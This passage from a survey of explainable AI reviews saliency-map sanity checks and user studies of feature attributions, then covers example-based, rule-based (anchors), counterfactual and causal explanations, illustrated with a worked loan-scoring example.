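Saliency maps can fail more completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and, in a separate test, trained networks on images with random labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change under both tests, but some methods produced much the same picture. The researchers compared these methods to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using a model. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods the researchers tested fully passed. Many still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that did no better than guessing.

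Other researchers have objected that the results of these tests depend on the images used. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) described a revised test that combined several objects in one picture. Guided backpropagation passed this test after failing the original. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a method on similar images, but it does not prove that the method's explanations never depend on the model.

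### What people understand from attributions

Rong, Leemann and colleagues reviewed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022). In these studies, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model, but had mixed effects on tests of what they actually understood. Explanations could also make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes, as Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in a series of experiments published in 2021.

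*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) directly compared attributions with no explanation by asking 335 people to predict an AI's decisions about incomes, forest types or wines, each described by five attributes. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw importance charts, which showed only the features that supported the output, or attribution charts, which also showed the features that counted against it. After practice with feedback, participants who had been given charts made predictions both with and without them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

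| Group and test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Importance, with chart | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Attribution, with chart | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Importance, without chart | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| Attribution, without chart | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |

People scored high with the attribution chart because its bars add up to the model's output, so the total gives away the answer. In a preliminary study with 20 students, everyone who saw attributions roughly added up the bars. They could do this correctly without knowing why alcohol matters to a wine's label. Scores without the chart are a better test of what people had learned about the model. The main text of *CoAX* reports a significant lasting benefit, but its detailed results show a significant advantage over no explanation in only one of six comparisons, for importance charts with wine.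 A modest benefit was also hard to detect because only about one in seven participants was in the group without explanations.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found no clear benefit from feature importance scores. Their 236 participants first estimated house prices from ten features with the AI's prediction in view. Those who also saw the scores came slightly closer to the true price than those without an explanation, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants then had to guess what the AI would predict for other houses, without seeing its prediction or an explanation. Having seen the scores earlier made no significant difference. Both studies suggest that people learn little from these charts that they can use without them.

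Explanations may fail to help users because they misrepresent how the model works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people. They saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether the line had a peak or a valley at one point. A heatmap highlighted part of each line, overlapping the correct part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants correctly predicted the AI's choice 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent of the time, respectively, when guessing would give 50 per cent. People did better with more correct heatmaps, but even with perfect ones, only 23 of 51 got at least 80 per cent right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show how much even the perfect ones helped.

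The way an explanation is displayed also affects how well people understand it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 438 people seven loan decisions, using one of six kinds of chart for each person. LIME's bar chart had the highest average comprehension score, 41.2, just ahead of a SHAP chart at 39.7. Curves showing how the output varies with each feature scored 23.9, and rules scored 23.0. The researchers had given the charts the same contributions wherever possible, so LIME's lead reflects its layout rather than its algorithm. The questions were about what the model had decided and which features had pushed it there, which favours charts that show this directly. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), however, experts consulted about European data protection law described a SHAP plot as anything from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult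 for me", and one preferred written text.

People are also poor judges of how much they have understood. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the correlation between felt and measured comprehension was only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Of the people who saw Baer and colleagues' least accurate heatmaps, 37 per cent said they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did only slightly better than guessing. People's preferences are no better a guide to understanding. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people identified objects in photographs that showed only the regions an explanation had picked out. They were right 91.7 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7 per cent with the new method, MorphoSHAP, but they chose MorphoSHAP as the clearest explanation in 60.1 per cent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2 per cent.

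## Explanations by example and by rule

An example-based explanation shows one or more cases from the data, usually with the model's output for each. A rule-based explanation states conditions under which the model gives a particular output. An applicant who can't use a chart of feature contributions may still follow a comparison with a similar past case, or a short condition that is enough for refusal. With examples, the applicant has to infer the general pattern (induction), while with a rule they have to apply it to their own case (deduction).

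### Finding a similar case

The most common kind of example is the nearest neighbour, the past case most similar to the present one. Finding it requires a measure of distance, such as the standardised Euclidean distance:

d(x, z) = √ Σ [(xᵢ − zᵢ) / σᵢ]²

Here xᵢ and zᵢ are the values of feature i for the applicant and the past case. The standard deviation, σᵢ, measures how widely that feature varies in the data.

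Suppose the standard deviations are 15 for income, 10 for the debt ratio, 4 for years in the job and 0.8 for missed payments. One past applicant had an income of 42, a debt ratio of 33, two years in the job and one missed payment, which gives a distance of about 0.35 from our applicant. Another differed from our applicant only in having a second missed payment, which gives a distance of 1.25. If we did not divide by σᵢ, the distances would be 3 and 1, and the second past applicant would be nearer, because an extra missed payment would count no more than an extra thousand of income.

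The lender's formula gives the nearest neighbour a score of −1.18, so the lender refused that person too. But because the neighbour resembles the applicant in all four features, the applicant can't tell whether the reason was the low income, the debts, the short time in the job, the missed payment or some combination. Another example can narrow this down. Someone with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 20, five years in the job and one missed payment scores 0.8 and gets the loan, so one missed payment is not enough for a refusal. The applicant would need many such examples to work out the weights. If the applicant and the neighbour both rent their homes, the applicant also can't tell from the neighbour's case that the formula ignores housing.

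The distance formula has a similar weakness because it includes nothing from the model. If the lender's file recorded housing, the search would count it whether or not the model used it. One remedy is a "twin system", which *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes as transferring a black box's feature weights to a nearest-neighbour model so that the retrieved cases agree better with the black box's decisions.

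*Comparables XAI* (2026) adds a trace of the adjustments that lead from the example to the present case. In the loan example, the trace would start at the neighbour's −1.18. Lowering income from 42 to 40 gives −1.28, raising the debt ratio from 33 to 35 gives −1.40, and adding a year in the job gives the applicant's −1.30. The trace shows the applicant how much each difference changes the result, but it does so by adding the feature effects that the example alone left out.

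### Prototypes and influential cases

A prototype is a case chosen as typical of a class. The lender might show a typical refused applicant with an income of 35, a debt ratio of 40, two years in the job and two missed payments. Ma notes that researchers often show prototypes before people start work with a system, to give them a general idea of the model, whereas nearest neighbours explain a single output.

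*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that designers should use prototypes more for tables of data. People tend to judge how likely something is by its resemblance to a stereotype, and a prototype replaces that stereotype with a case from the model's own data. The argument draws mainly on cognitive science and assumes that people can recognise what makes the case typical. According to *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), prototype methods often presuppose knowledge that non-experts lack. Somebody who can't read a script may not see why one handwritten character is a good specimen. The paper also cites earlier research in which cases near the boundary between two classes were often more informative than nearest neighbours. The typical refusal above scores −2.45, so it reveals little about the lender's cutoff, while a past applicant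 who scored −0.1 would reveal more.

Influential cases are training cases that had a large effect on the model. The direct way to measure the influence of a training case z on the output for x is to train the model again without it:

influence(z, x) = f(x) − f₋z(x)

Here f is the original model and f₋z is the model trained on everything except z. Retraining a large model for every case would take far too long, so researchers use approximations such as the influence functions that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to machine learning in 2017.

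An influential case need not resemble the one being decided. For example, a past borrower who had a high income and enormous debts and defaulted might have increased the formula's penalty for debt, and so contributed more to the refusal than the nearest neighbour did. Seeing this case would be useful to a developer looking for a wrongly recorded default, but would probably baffle the applicant.

### Trees, lists and sets of rules

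A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path from the first question to a decision is a rule. A rule list puts its rules in order, and the first one whose conditions are met decides the case. In the list "refuse anyone with three missed payments; otherwise approve anyone with a debt ratio under 20", the second rule is false if read alone, because it doesn't apply to people the first rule refuses. In a decision set, each rule can be read alone. All three can serve as the model itself or as an approximation of a black-box model.

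Even the loan formula is awkward to express in rules. For somebody with three years in the job and one missed payment, the lender requires an income of at least 24 + 1.2 × the debt ratio. The required income therefore rises from 54 to 60 to 66 as the debt ratio goes from 25 to 30 to 35. Rules with fixed cut-offs can only approximate this steady rise in steps. With ten bands of debt, six bands of years in the job and four possible numbers of missed payments, the lender would need 240 income cut-offs for that approximation.

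*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, describes a controlled study in which Menaka Narayanan and colleagues varied the complexity of decision sets with 600 online workers. According to a summary by Paterakis and colleagues, the study found that longer explanations, repeated variables and more separate ideas made people slower and less satisfied.

### Anchors

One way to keep rules short is to explain only one output at a time. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed a method that looks for a rule, called an anchor, for a single output. When the anchor holds, the model almost always gives that output, whatever the values of the other features. They had found that people could misapply the weights from LIME, their earlier method. For a film review containing "not bad", LIME might show that "not" counts towards a positive verdict, and a reader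 might expect it to do the same in a review containing "not good". The anchor for the first review is the pair of words "not" and "bad", which applies only where both occur.

Two quantities describe an anchor:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | A(z) = 1 )

coverage(A) = P( A(z) = 1 )

- f is the model and x is the case to explain.
- z is an altered version of the case, drawn at random.
- A(z) = 1 means that z meets all the conditions of rule A.

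Precision is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same output as x. Coverage is the share of all cases that meet the rule.

Suppose the method draws 1,000 altered applicants, and 80 of them have an income below 50, a debt ratio of at least 30, at most seven years in the job and at least one missed payment. If the lender refuses all 80, this rule has a precision of 100 per cent and a coverage of 8 per cent. If we drop the conditions on years and missed payments, 200 applicants might meet the rule and the lender might refuse 192 of them. Precision falls to 96 per cent, but coverage rises to 20 per cent. The method looks for the widest coverage among rules that reach a set precision, τ:

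maximise coverage(A), provided that P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The second probability is needed because the method estimates precision from a sample, and δ is the accepted risk that the estimate is wrong. *Anchors* sets τ at 95 per cent, and at that value the method selects the shorter rule. An applicant who reads this rule can't tell whether they resemble the 192 or the eight exceptions.

Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the basic version builds one up:

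1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Make a set of candidates by adding one more condition that is true of x.
3. Sample altered cases that meet each candidate and run them through the model, taking more samples where the best candidates are hard to separate.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest estimated precision.
5. Stop if it reaches τ with enough certainty. Otherwise return to step 2.

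This procedure stops at the first rule that is precise enough, without calculating coverage, on the assumption that short rules usually cover more cases.

Some of the resulting rules exposed faults in the models. For one model that answers questions about photographs, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the word "What", and the model also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. A model that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again had an anchor that included being male and black. For a model of Lending Club loans, a credit score of 649 or less was alone enough to predict a bad loan. Scores in the middle range also needed a condition on the size of the loan, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that cases close to a model's decision boundary may need longer anchors. Borderline applicants may therefore get the most complicated explanations, although they have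 the most to gain from them.

In a user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases with less effort and higher precision when they had anchors than when they had weights or no explanation. Precision was measured only on the cases where people felt able to make a prediction, so an explanation that makes clear where it applies can score well even if people can't predict the model's behaviour on other cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that neither rules nor weights had done consistently better in earlier comparisons. One broader study, for example, found that LIME's weights helped people predict a model's outputs more than rules did.

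### What rules and examples leave out

The four-condition loan rule is exact, because the lender refuses every applicant it covers. The highest-scoring of these applicants has an income just under 50, a debt ratio of 30, seven years in the job and one missed payment, and scores just under −0.1, which is too low for a loan.

The rule doesn't show what happens to applicants it doesn't cover. It would no longer apply to our applicant if their income rose to 50, or if they had no missed payments, but in either case the score would be −0.8 and the lender would still refuse. The lender would approve the loan at an income of 66, but the rule doesn't distinguish this case from the other two. The formula also has no threshold at 50, and an income of 49.9 adds only 0.01 points less than one of 50.1. Anchors have to divide continuous features into bands, and the Alan Turing Institute lists the resulting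 arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations.

A sufficient condition may also not be the reason the applicant is looking for. The lender refuses everyone with an income of 45 or less, a debt ratio of at least 30 and at most five years in the job, even if they have never missed a payment. Our applicant meets both this rule and the longer one. Both rules are true, but which one the applicant sees would affect whether they think the missed payment mattered.

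Examples mislead most easily where the data are uneven. Suppose the lender has seen few people with both high incomes and high debts. An applicant with an income of 150, a debt ratio of 90, three years in the job and one missed payment scores 0.9 and gets the loan. The nearest past case might be a refused applicant with an income of 90, a debt ratio of 80, the same job history and missed payment, and a score of −1.5. This case is too distant to explain the approval. As Ma describes, many methods avoid such contradictions by searching only among cases with the same label. The user then sees only examples that agree with the output, even when the support for it is weak. A lender could guard against this by reporting how far each example is from the applicant and how many nearby cases had the other outcome.

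### Rules and examples for insulin advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compares the two types most directly. Healthy participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and were using a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group saw rules that gave the threshold behind the advice. Another saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had (cases with a different outcome are classed with contrastive explanations). A control group saw only the advice. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so errors by an explanation algorithm could not affect the results.

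In the first experiment, which tested understanding, 45 participants worked through 18 situations with advice. For 30 new situations, they then predicted the advice and named the factor that would decide it. In the second experiment, another 45 people learned from feedback that the advice was right only two-thirds of the time. They then chose a dose in 30 situations while seeing the advice and any explanation provided. The table compares each type of explanation with no explanation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

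| Measure | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.796) |
| Predicting the advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.283) |
| Following the advice | More often (p = 0.049) | More often (p < 0.001) |
| Choosing the right dose | No significant difference | No significant difference |

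Rules helped people learn which factor mattered, as expected since the rules name it, but did not help them predict what the system would do. Participants in both explanation groups said afterwards that they had trouble applying what they had seen to new situations. Participants' feeling of understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

Both types of explanation made people follow the advice more often, although a third of it was wrong. The evidence is stronger for examples, because the result for rules only just reached significance, after the researchers excluded a participant who followed the advice a third of the time. The difference between rules and examples was not significant.

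The study's design may have put examples at a disadvantage. The imaginary system used thresholds on single factors, which a rule can state directly, and van der Waa and colleagues acknowledged that 18 situations may have been too few for people to infer the thresholds from examples. The task was also easy, because people without explanations already named the deciding factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 33 per cent. With about 15 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed moderate effects.

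### Which examples to show

*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of example in a study of 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Normative examples were other people's drawings of the object the user meant to draw. Comparative examples were similar-looking drawings of other objects.

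When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the network better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve these ratings, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations. The higher capability ratings are a doubtful sign of success because people gave them just after the network had made a mistake. The study measured how well people felt they understood the network, and they could well learn more from an example that reveals a weakness than from one that impresses them.

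### Later comparisons

Users' trust in the two types of explanation also varies with the task. According to Rong and colleagues, one study found that people trusted rules more than examples when making decisions with an AI's help, but trusted examples more in proxy tasks, such as predicting the AI's output. Both types improved the joint performance of the person and the AI, with no significant difference between them.

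Examples were also persuasive in two larger experiments. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 659 people identified handwritten digits and 665 judged whether reviews were positive or negative. In both tasks, examples were the most persuasive type of explanation, even when the AI was wrong. The effects of rules varied with the task and with how uncertain the AI was.

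The closest recent extension, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, did not find this effect. It gave 288 people eight loan applications, each with 11 features, and the AI was right about five of them. One group saw the three nearest neighbours by standardised Euclidean distance, with highlights on any values that differed from the applicant's. Another saw an anchor with its precision and coverage. Neither type significantly improved accuracy, and examples had no measurable effect on reliance or mental effort. Three neighbours with 11 features each gave people 33 values to compare, far more than in the insulin study, which might explain why they made so little use of the examples.

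The participants' comments on both types of explanation were evenly divided. Eleven people found the examples a quick, easy way to compare applications, and eleven said the examples lacked detail or were hard to trust fully. Twelve found the rules useful, and twelve found them hard to understand, often because the rules came without reasoning. One participant complained that some rules contained more information than others, which made the decisions harder.

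Examples did better than feature-based explanations in two studies, neither of which tested rules. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found that people made better decisions with examples. In the human results that *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses as its reference, nearest neighbours ranked first, ahead of highlighted features and a control condition, in both an income task and a task based on short biographies. In the paper's own tests of language models, the control condition has no AI prediction, so a comparison with it can't separate the benefit of the examples from that of the AI's prediction.

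## Contrastive, counterfactual and causal explanations

A person who is refused a loan may ask why a colleague got one, what would happen if they paid off a debt, how they could qualify next year, or what caused the refusal. Each question needs a different type of explanation, but review articles often use the same name for two or more of these types.

### Four questions and their names

| Question | What the user supplies | What the answer gives | Loan example |
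|---|---|---|---|
| Why not? | An output they expected | The differences that account for not getting it | Approved applicants usually have lower debts. |
| What if? | A changed input | The output for that input | With a debt ratio of 25, the score would be −0.7 and the lender would still refuse. |
| How to? | An output they want | A change that would produce it | An income of 66 would be enough. |
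| Because of what? | Only their own case | A fact about the case that led to the output | The lender refused because the debt ratio was 35. |

A program can answer a what-if question by running the model once on the input the user has chosen, but to answer a how-to question it has to search many possible inputs for one that gives the chosen output. A patient user can also find such an input by asking one what-if question after another, as people do with an online loan calculator.

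Mohseni and colleagues call why-not explanations "contrastive" and how-to explanations "counterfactual", and put what-if explanations in a separate category. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of reviews, instead links "counterfactual" to what-if questions. Ma points out that researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. He matches them to "why not" and "how to be that", much as Mohseni and colleagues do, although his table of methods puts both types in one row.

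Merging contrastive and counterfactual explanations makes studies easier to count, but it hides a difference in what users need. According to Liao and Varshney, people ask "why not" when an output surprises them and "how to be that" when they want to change it. An answer to "how to be that" should therefore focus on changes that are small or within the person's control, while an answer to "why not" can include facts that nobody can change.

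### Comparing two applicants

A "why" question often leaves its contrast unstated. In an example from *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021), someone who asks why an AI system chose to hire Person X may want to know why it hired X rather than not hiring X, or rather than hiring Person Y. The loan applicant's question is ambiguous in the same way, because the applicant may have in mind a particular colleague whose loan the lender approved.

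| Feature | Applicant | Colleague | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | 0.25 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 35 | 22 | 0.78 |
| Years in job | 3 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Score | −1.3 | 0.33 | 1.63 |

Debt and the missed payment account for most of the gap. The colleague's score would have been −0.45 with the applicant's debt ratio and −0.17 with one missed payment, so the colleague would have been refused the loan with either change alone. The colleague would still have got the loan with an income of 40 (a score of 0.08) or three years in the job (0.23).

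"You have more debt and a missed payment" is therefore a fair answer to the why-not question, but it answers the how-to question poorly, because an applicant who matched the colleague on those two features would gain only 1.28 of the 1.3 points they need.

The answer also depends on the choice of colleague. A colleague with an income of 70 and otherwise the same file as the applicant scores 0.2 and gets the loan. The applicant's debts can't explain this difference in outcome, because both people have the same debt ratio. When a program selects the comparison, it therefore also determines which reason the user sees.

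### Searching for a counterfactual

Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) recounts their definition, in which an explanation states which input values would have produced a different score if "all other variables had remained constant". One of their examples is an applicant who would have got a loan with an income of £45,000.

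Finding such values is an optimisation problem, which in its simplest form is:

minimise d(x, x′), provided that f(x′) is the wanted output

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the changed case, f is the model and d is a measure of distance. The changed case x′ must lead to the other outcome while differing as little as possible from x.

The loan applicant, who is 1.3 points short, could qualify with an income of 66, a debt ratio of about 13.3, or 13 more years in the job. Removing the missed payment alone would not be enough, because it adds only half a point. The applicant could also combine smaller changes, since an income of 54 with a debt ratio of 25 brings the score to exactly 0.

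Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the program measures distance. The table compares the standardised Euclidean distance from the nearest-neighbour example with a plain sum of the same scaled changes.

| Changed case | Euclidean distance | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Income 66 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Debt ratio 13.3 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Income 54, debt ratio 25 | 1.37 | 1.93 |
| Income 51.8, debt ratio 28.7, 4.7 years in job, 0.67 missed payments | 1.17 | 2.25 |

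The case in the bottom row is the nearest by Euclidean distance, because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones. It is useless as advice because nobody can miss two-thirds of a payment. If the program adds up the changes instead, the best answer is to raise income alone. The choice of formula therefore determines what the letter recommends, though the applicant will probably never hear about it.

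Researchers call an explanation that changes few features "sparse". There is little evidence that people prefer these shorter explanations, though designers often assume they do. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) mentions one study whose participants seemed to prefer counterfactuals with three or four differences.

A counterfactual should also describe a case that could exist. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) separates plausibility, which requires the changed case to resemble realistic cases in the data, from feasibility, which requires an action that people could carry out. For example, a counterfactual in which a loan applicant has spent sixteen years in the same job is plausible, but it isn't feasible for someone who wants the loan this year.

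Plausibility matters for images because the smallest change that flips a neural network's label may be a pattern of faint noise that no viewer would notice. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example, and *Semantics and explanation* argues that counterfactual methods produce them in deep neural networks. Even realistic pictures can yield baffling counterfactuals. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that a network labelled "banana". The network labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual "If the shovel had been red, the network would have labelled the picture 'dragonfly'" is true, but it helps only a reader who can guess that the network relies too much on the colour yellow.

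Counterfactuals that exactly meet the lender's cut-off are also fragile. If the applicant's income reached 66 but their debt ratio rose from 35 to 36, they would score −0.06 and be refused again. A cautious lender would recommend a change that leaves some margin.

Because many counterfactuals can be valid, one approach is to give several. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) quotes the argument that a single counterfactual may involve a fact the person cannot change, even when they could have changed something else. It offers a method for generating a varied set automatically. A list of three or four options would suit the loan applicant better than any one of them, though it would take longer to read and would still leave out most of the combinations of changes that would work.

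### What the applicant can change

Advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision goes by the name of algorithmic recourse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that specialists use "counterfactual" and "recourse" interchangeably, but its own definition of recourse refers to actions rather than to changed data:

minimise cost(a; x), provided that f(a(x)) ≠ f(x)

Here a is an action, such as selling a car, a(x) is the applicant's file afterwards, and the cost is whatever the action requires of the person. This describes the applicant's problem better, because applicants can change their debt ratio only indirectly, through their actions.

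People with identical files can differ in which changes they can make and how hard those changes are. One applicant can sell their car and pay off its loan, while another needs the car to get to work. Designers can rule out changes that are impossible for everyone, such as becoming younger, but they can't know in advance which applicants need a car. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* therefore studies limits that each person sets for themselves and describes a short series of prompts for asking about them.

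Sometimes none of the relevant conditions can be changed. The user study of smart homes and offices in *From Facts to Foils* (2025) included such a scene, where the counterfactual and causal explanations served the same purpose and differed only in wording. Similarly, neither "if you had not missed a payment" nor "because you missed a payment" helps an applicant who wants to alter the record.

### Changes that bring other changes with them

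The figure of 66 holds only if income rises while everything else in the file stays the same, which may be impossible for the applicant. Suppose they can earn more only by changing jobs. Their years in the job would then fall from 3 to 0, lowering their score by 0.3 points. With the debt ratio still at 35, they would need an income of 72. If they took a job that paid the suggested 66, they would score −0.3 and the lender would refuse them again.

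The debt ratio would not really stay at 35, either. It is debt as a percentage of income, so the applicant owes 14 thousand, and the ratio falls as the income rises. To take account of this, we need a structural causal model, a set of equations that show how each variable depends on others. For an applicant who moves to a new job, the equations are:

- years in job = 0
- debt ratio = 100 × 14 / income
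- missed payments = 1
- s = −1.0 + 0.05 × income − 0.06 × debt ratio + 0.10 × years in job − 0.50 × missed payments

Substituting the other lines into the last one gives s = −1.5 + 0.05 × income − 84 / income, which reaches 0 at an income of about 59. The income in the original counterfactual is therefore higher than the applicant needs if their debts stay at 14 thousand, and lower than they need if their debts grow along with their pay. The counterfactual is still a correct statement about the formula, but it does not predict what would happen to a person who changed jobs.

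*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* reports that earlier research had shown that recourse advice must take such links into account to be both achievable and require as little effort as possible. This is difficult because it requires knowing the equations. The lender knows its own formula, but it would have to guess how a new job affects an applicant's debts.

Even correct equations describe the applicant only as they are now. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) argue that existing methods treat a person who reapplies as the same case with a few values changed. But circumstances the lender can't see, such as the applicant's health, may change between its two decisions. Their framework lets some hidden conditions persist and others change. To estimate the effects of recourse, it can use a copula, a function that describes how closely two quantities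 move together. With records of the same people before and after they acted, researchers can test whether the chosen copula fits, and the paper provides another method for when it doesn't. Few lenders are likely to have such records for rejected applicants, many of whom will have gone elsewhere.

### Causal explanation and intervention

The philosopher James Woodward defined causes by intervention, which means changing a variable from outside without separately changing the other causes of the outcome. The variable is a cause if some such intervention would change the outcome. A causal explanation names the cause and describes how the outcome depends on it.

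By this definition, "the lender refused because the debt ratio was 35" can be a true causal explanation of the model's output. We can test it by changing the ratio to 13, which turns the refusal into an approval. This test doesn't show why people default. The lender may penalise debt because past borrowers with high debts often defaulted, but those borrowers may have defaulted because they had unstable jobs, which also led them to borrow. To find out whether debt itself causes default, we would have to intervene on people's debts or make assumptions strong enough to replace that intervention.

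Woodward also required an explanation to include a generalisation that covers both the actual case and an alternative one. A single counterfactual doesn't include one, so readers have to infer it. Most people who are told that an income of 66 would have been enough would infer that higher incomes are always better and that 60 would have been closer than 50. Both inferences are right for the loan formula but could be wrong for a neural network, whose score might rise, fall and rise again between 40 and 66.

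Readers may also infer an unstated generalisation about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. One group considered nine factors without any mention of AI. Another learned that an AI system had used the factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, giving the higher salary the AI would have predicted if, for example, Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicted salary and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it.

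People who read the counterfactuals gave stronger recommendations to act on the factors than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). But they didn't consider the factors significantly better predictors than people who saw only the AI's prediction did (p = 0.36). This suggests that the counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about what would raise Tom's salary, rather than about what is associated with a high salary. The effect appeared for plants, expensive haircuts and penthouse flats, but not for education or employment sector, which people already thought worth acting on.

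A second experiment with 271 people replicated the result and tested a remedy. Some participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations rather than causes of higher pay. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note lowered the recommendations (p = 0.01) to about the level of those who had seen only a prediction. The researchers invented the AI system and its counterfactuals, some of which were deliberately absurd, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real lender. But a lender could add such a note in one or two sentences, and the experiment found no sign that it did harm.

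### What people learn from counterfactual and causal explanations

The psychologist Ruth Byrne began studying counterfactual reasoning long before XAI researchers took up the subject. In her account, people who hear "she passed because she had extra time" at first imagine one possibility, in which she had extra time and passed. People who hear "if she had had extra time, she would have passed" imagine both that possibility and what actually happened, which is that she had no extra time and failed. In eye-tracking experiments that support this account, people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both possibilities, while those who heard a causal statement looked only at the picture of the facts.

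A counterfactual should therefore convey more information than a causal explanation, but require more mental effort. People seem to avoid this effort if they can. When asked to reflect on an imagined bad event, they produce about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. They also use the two forms for different things. For example, they tend to name a drunk driver as the cause of a car crash, but imagine the victim taking another route home.

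Byrne also found that people readily abandon an inference when they think of a further condition. If people are told that lightning leads to a forest fire and then learn there was a storm, most conclude that there was a fire. Far fewer do so if they are also told that a fire needs dry leaves. Similarly, an applicant who reads "the lender refused because of your debts" may remember a friend with higher debts who got a loan. The applicant may then reject the explanation, even though it is true, because it leaves out the friend's income.

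Developers have rarely tested whether counterfactuals help people understand an AI system. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 21 per cent included any user testing and about 7 per cent tested specific properties of the method they proposed.

Their own study was one of the first large comparisons. The 127 participants used SafeLimit, a simulated app that calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving by applying a standard formula to five features (units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach was full). In a training phase, participants predicted the app's result for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also read a counterfactual explanation (for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4), another read a causal explanation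 ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the result. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. Satisfaction and trust scores were each the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5.

| Group | People | Correct predictions (per cent) | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
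| Verdict only | 43 | 59.0 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals were significantly more accurate than the control group (p = 0.003), but the gain was only about two more right answers in every 40. They were not significantly more accurate than people who read causal explanations (p = 0.245). Counterfactuals scored far higher than causal explanations on satisfaction and trust. Causal explanations scored slightly lower than no explanation, although those differences could be due to chance.

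The comparison slightly favoured counterfactuals because they contained an extra fact. Unlike "because he drank 4 units", "3 units instead of 4" shows where the limit lies for John. Warren and colleagues suggest this as one reason the causal explanations were rated low. The extra fact also makes the small difference in accuracy more surprising, since people who saw a value on each side of the limit for every training case learned hardly more than people who saw only one value.

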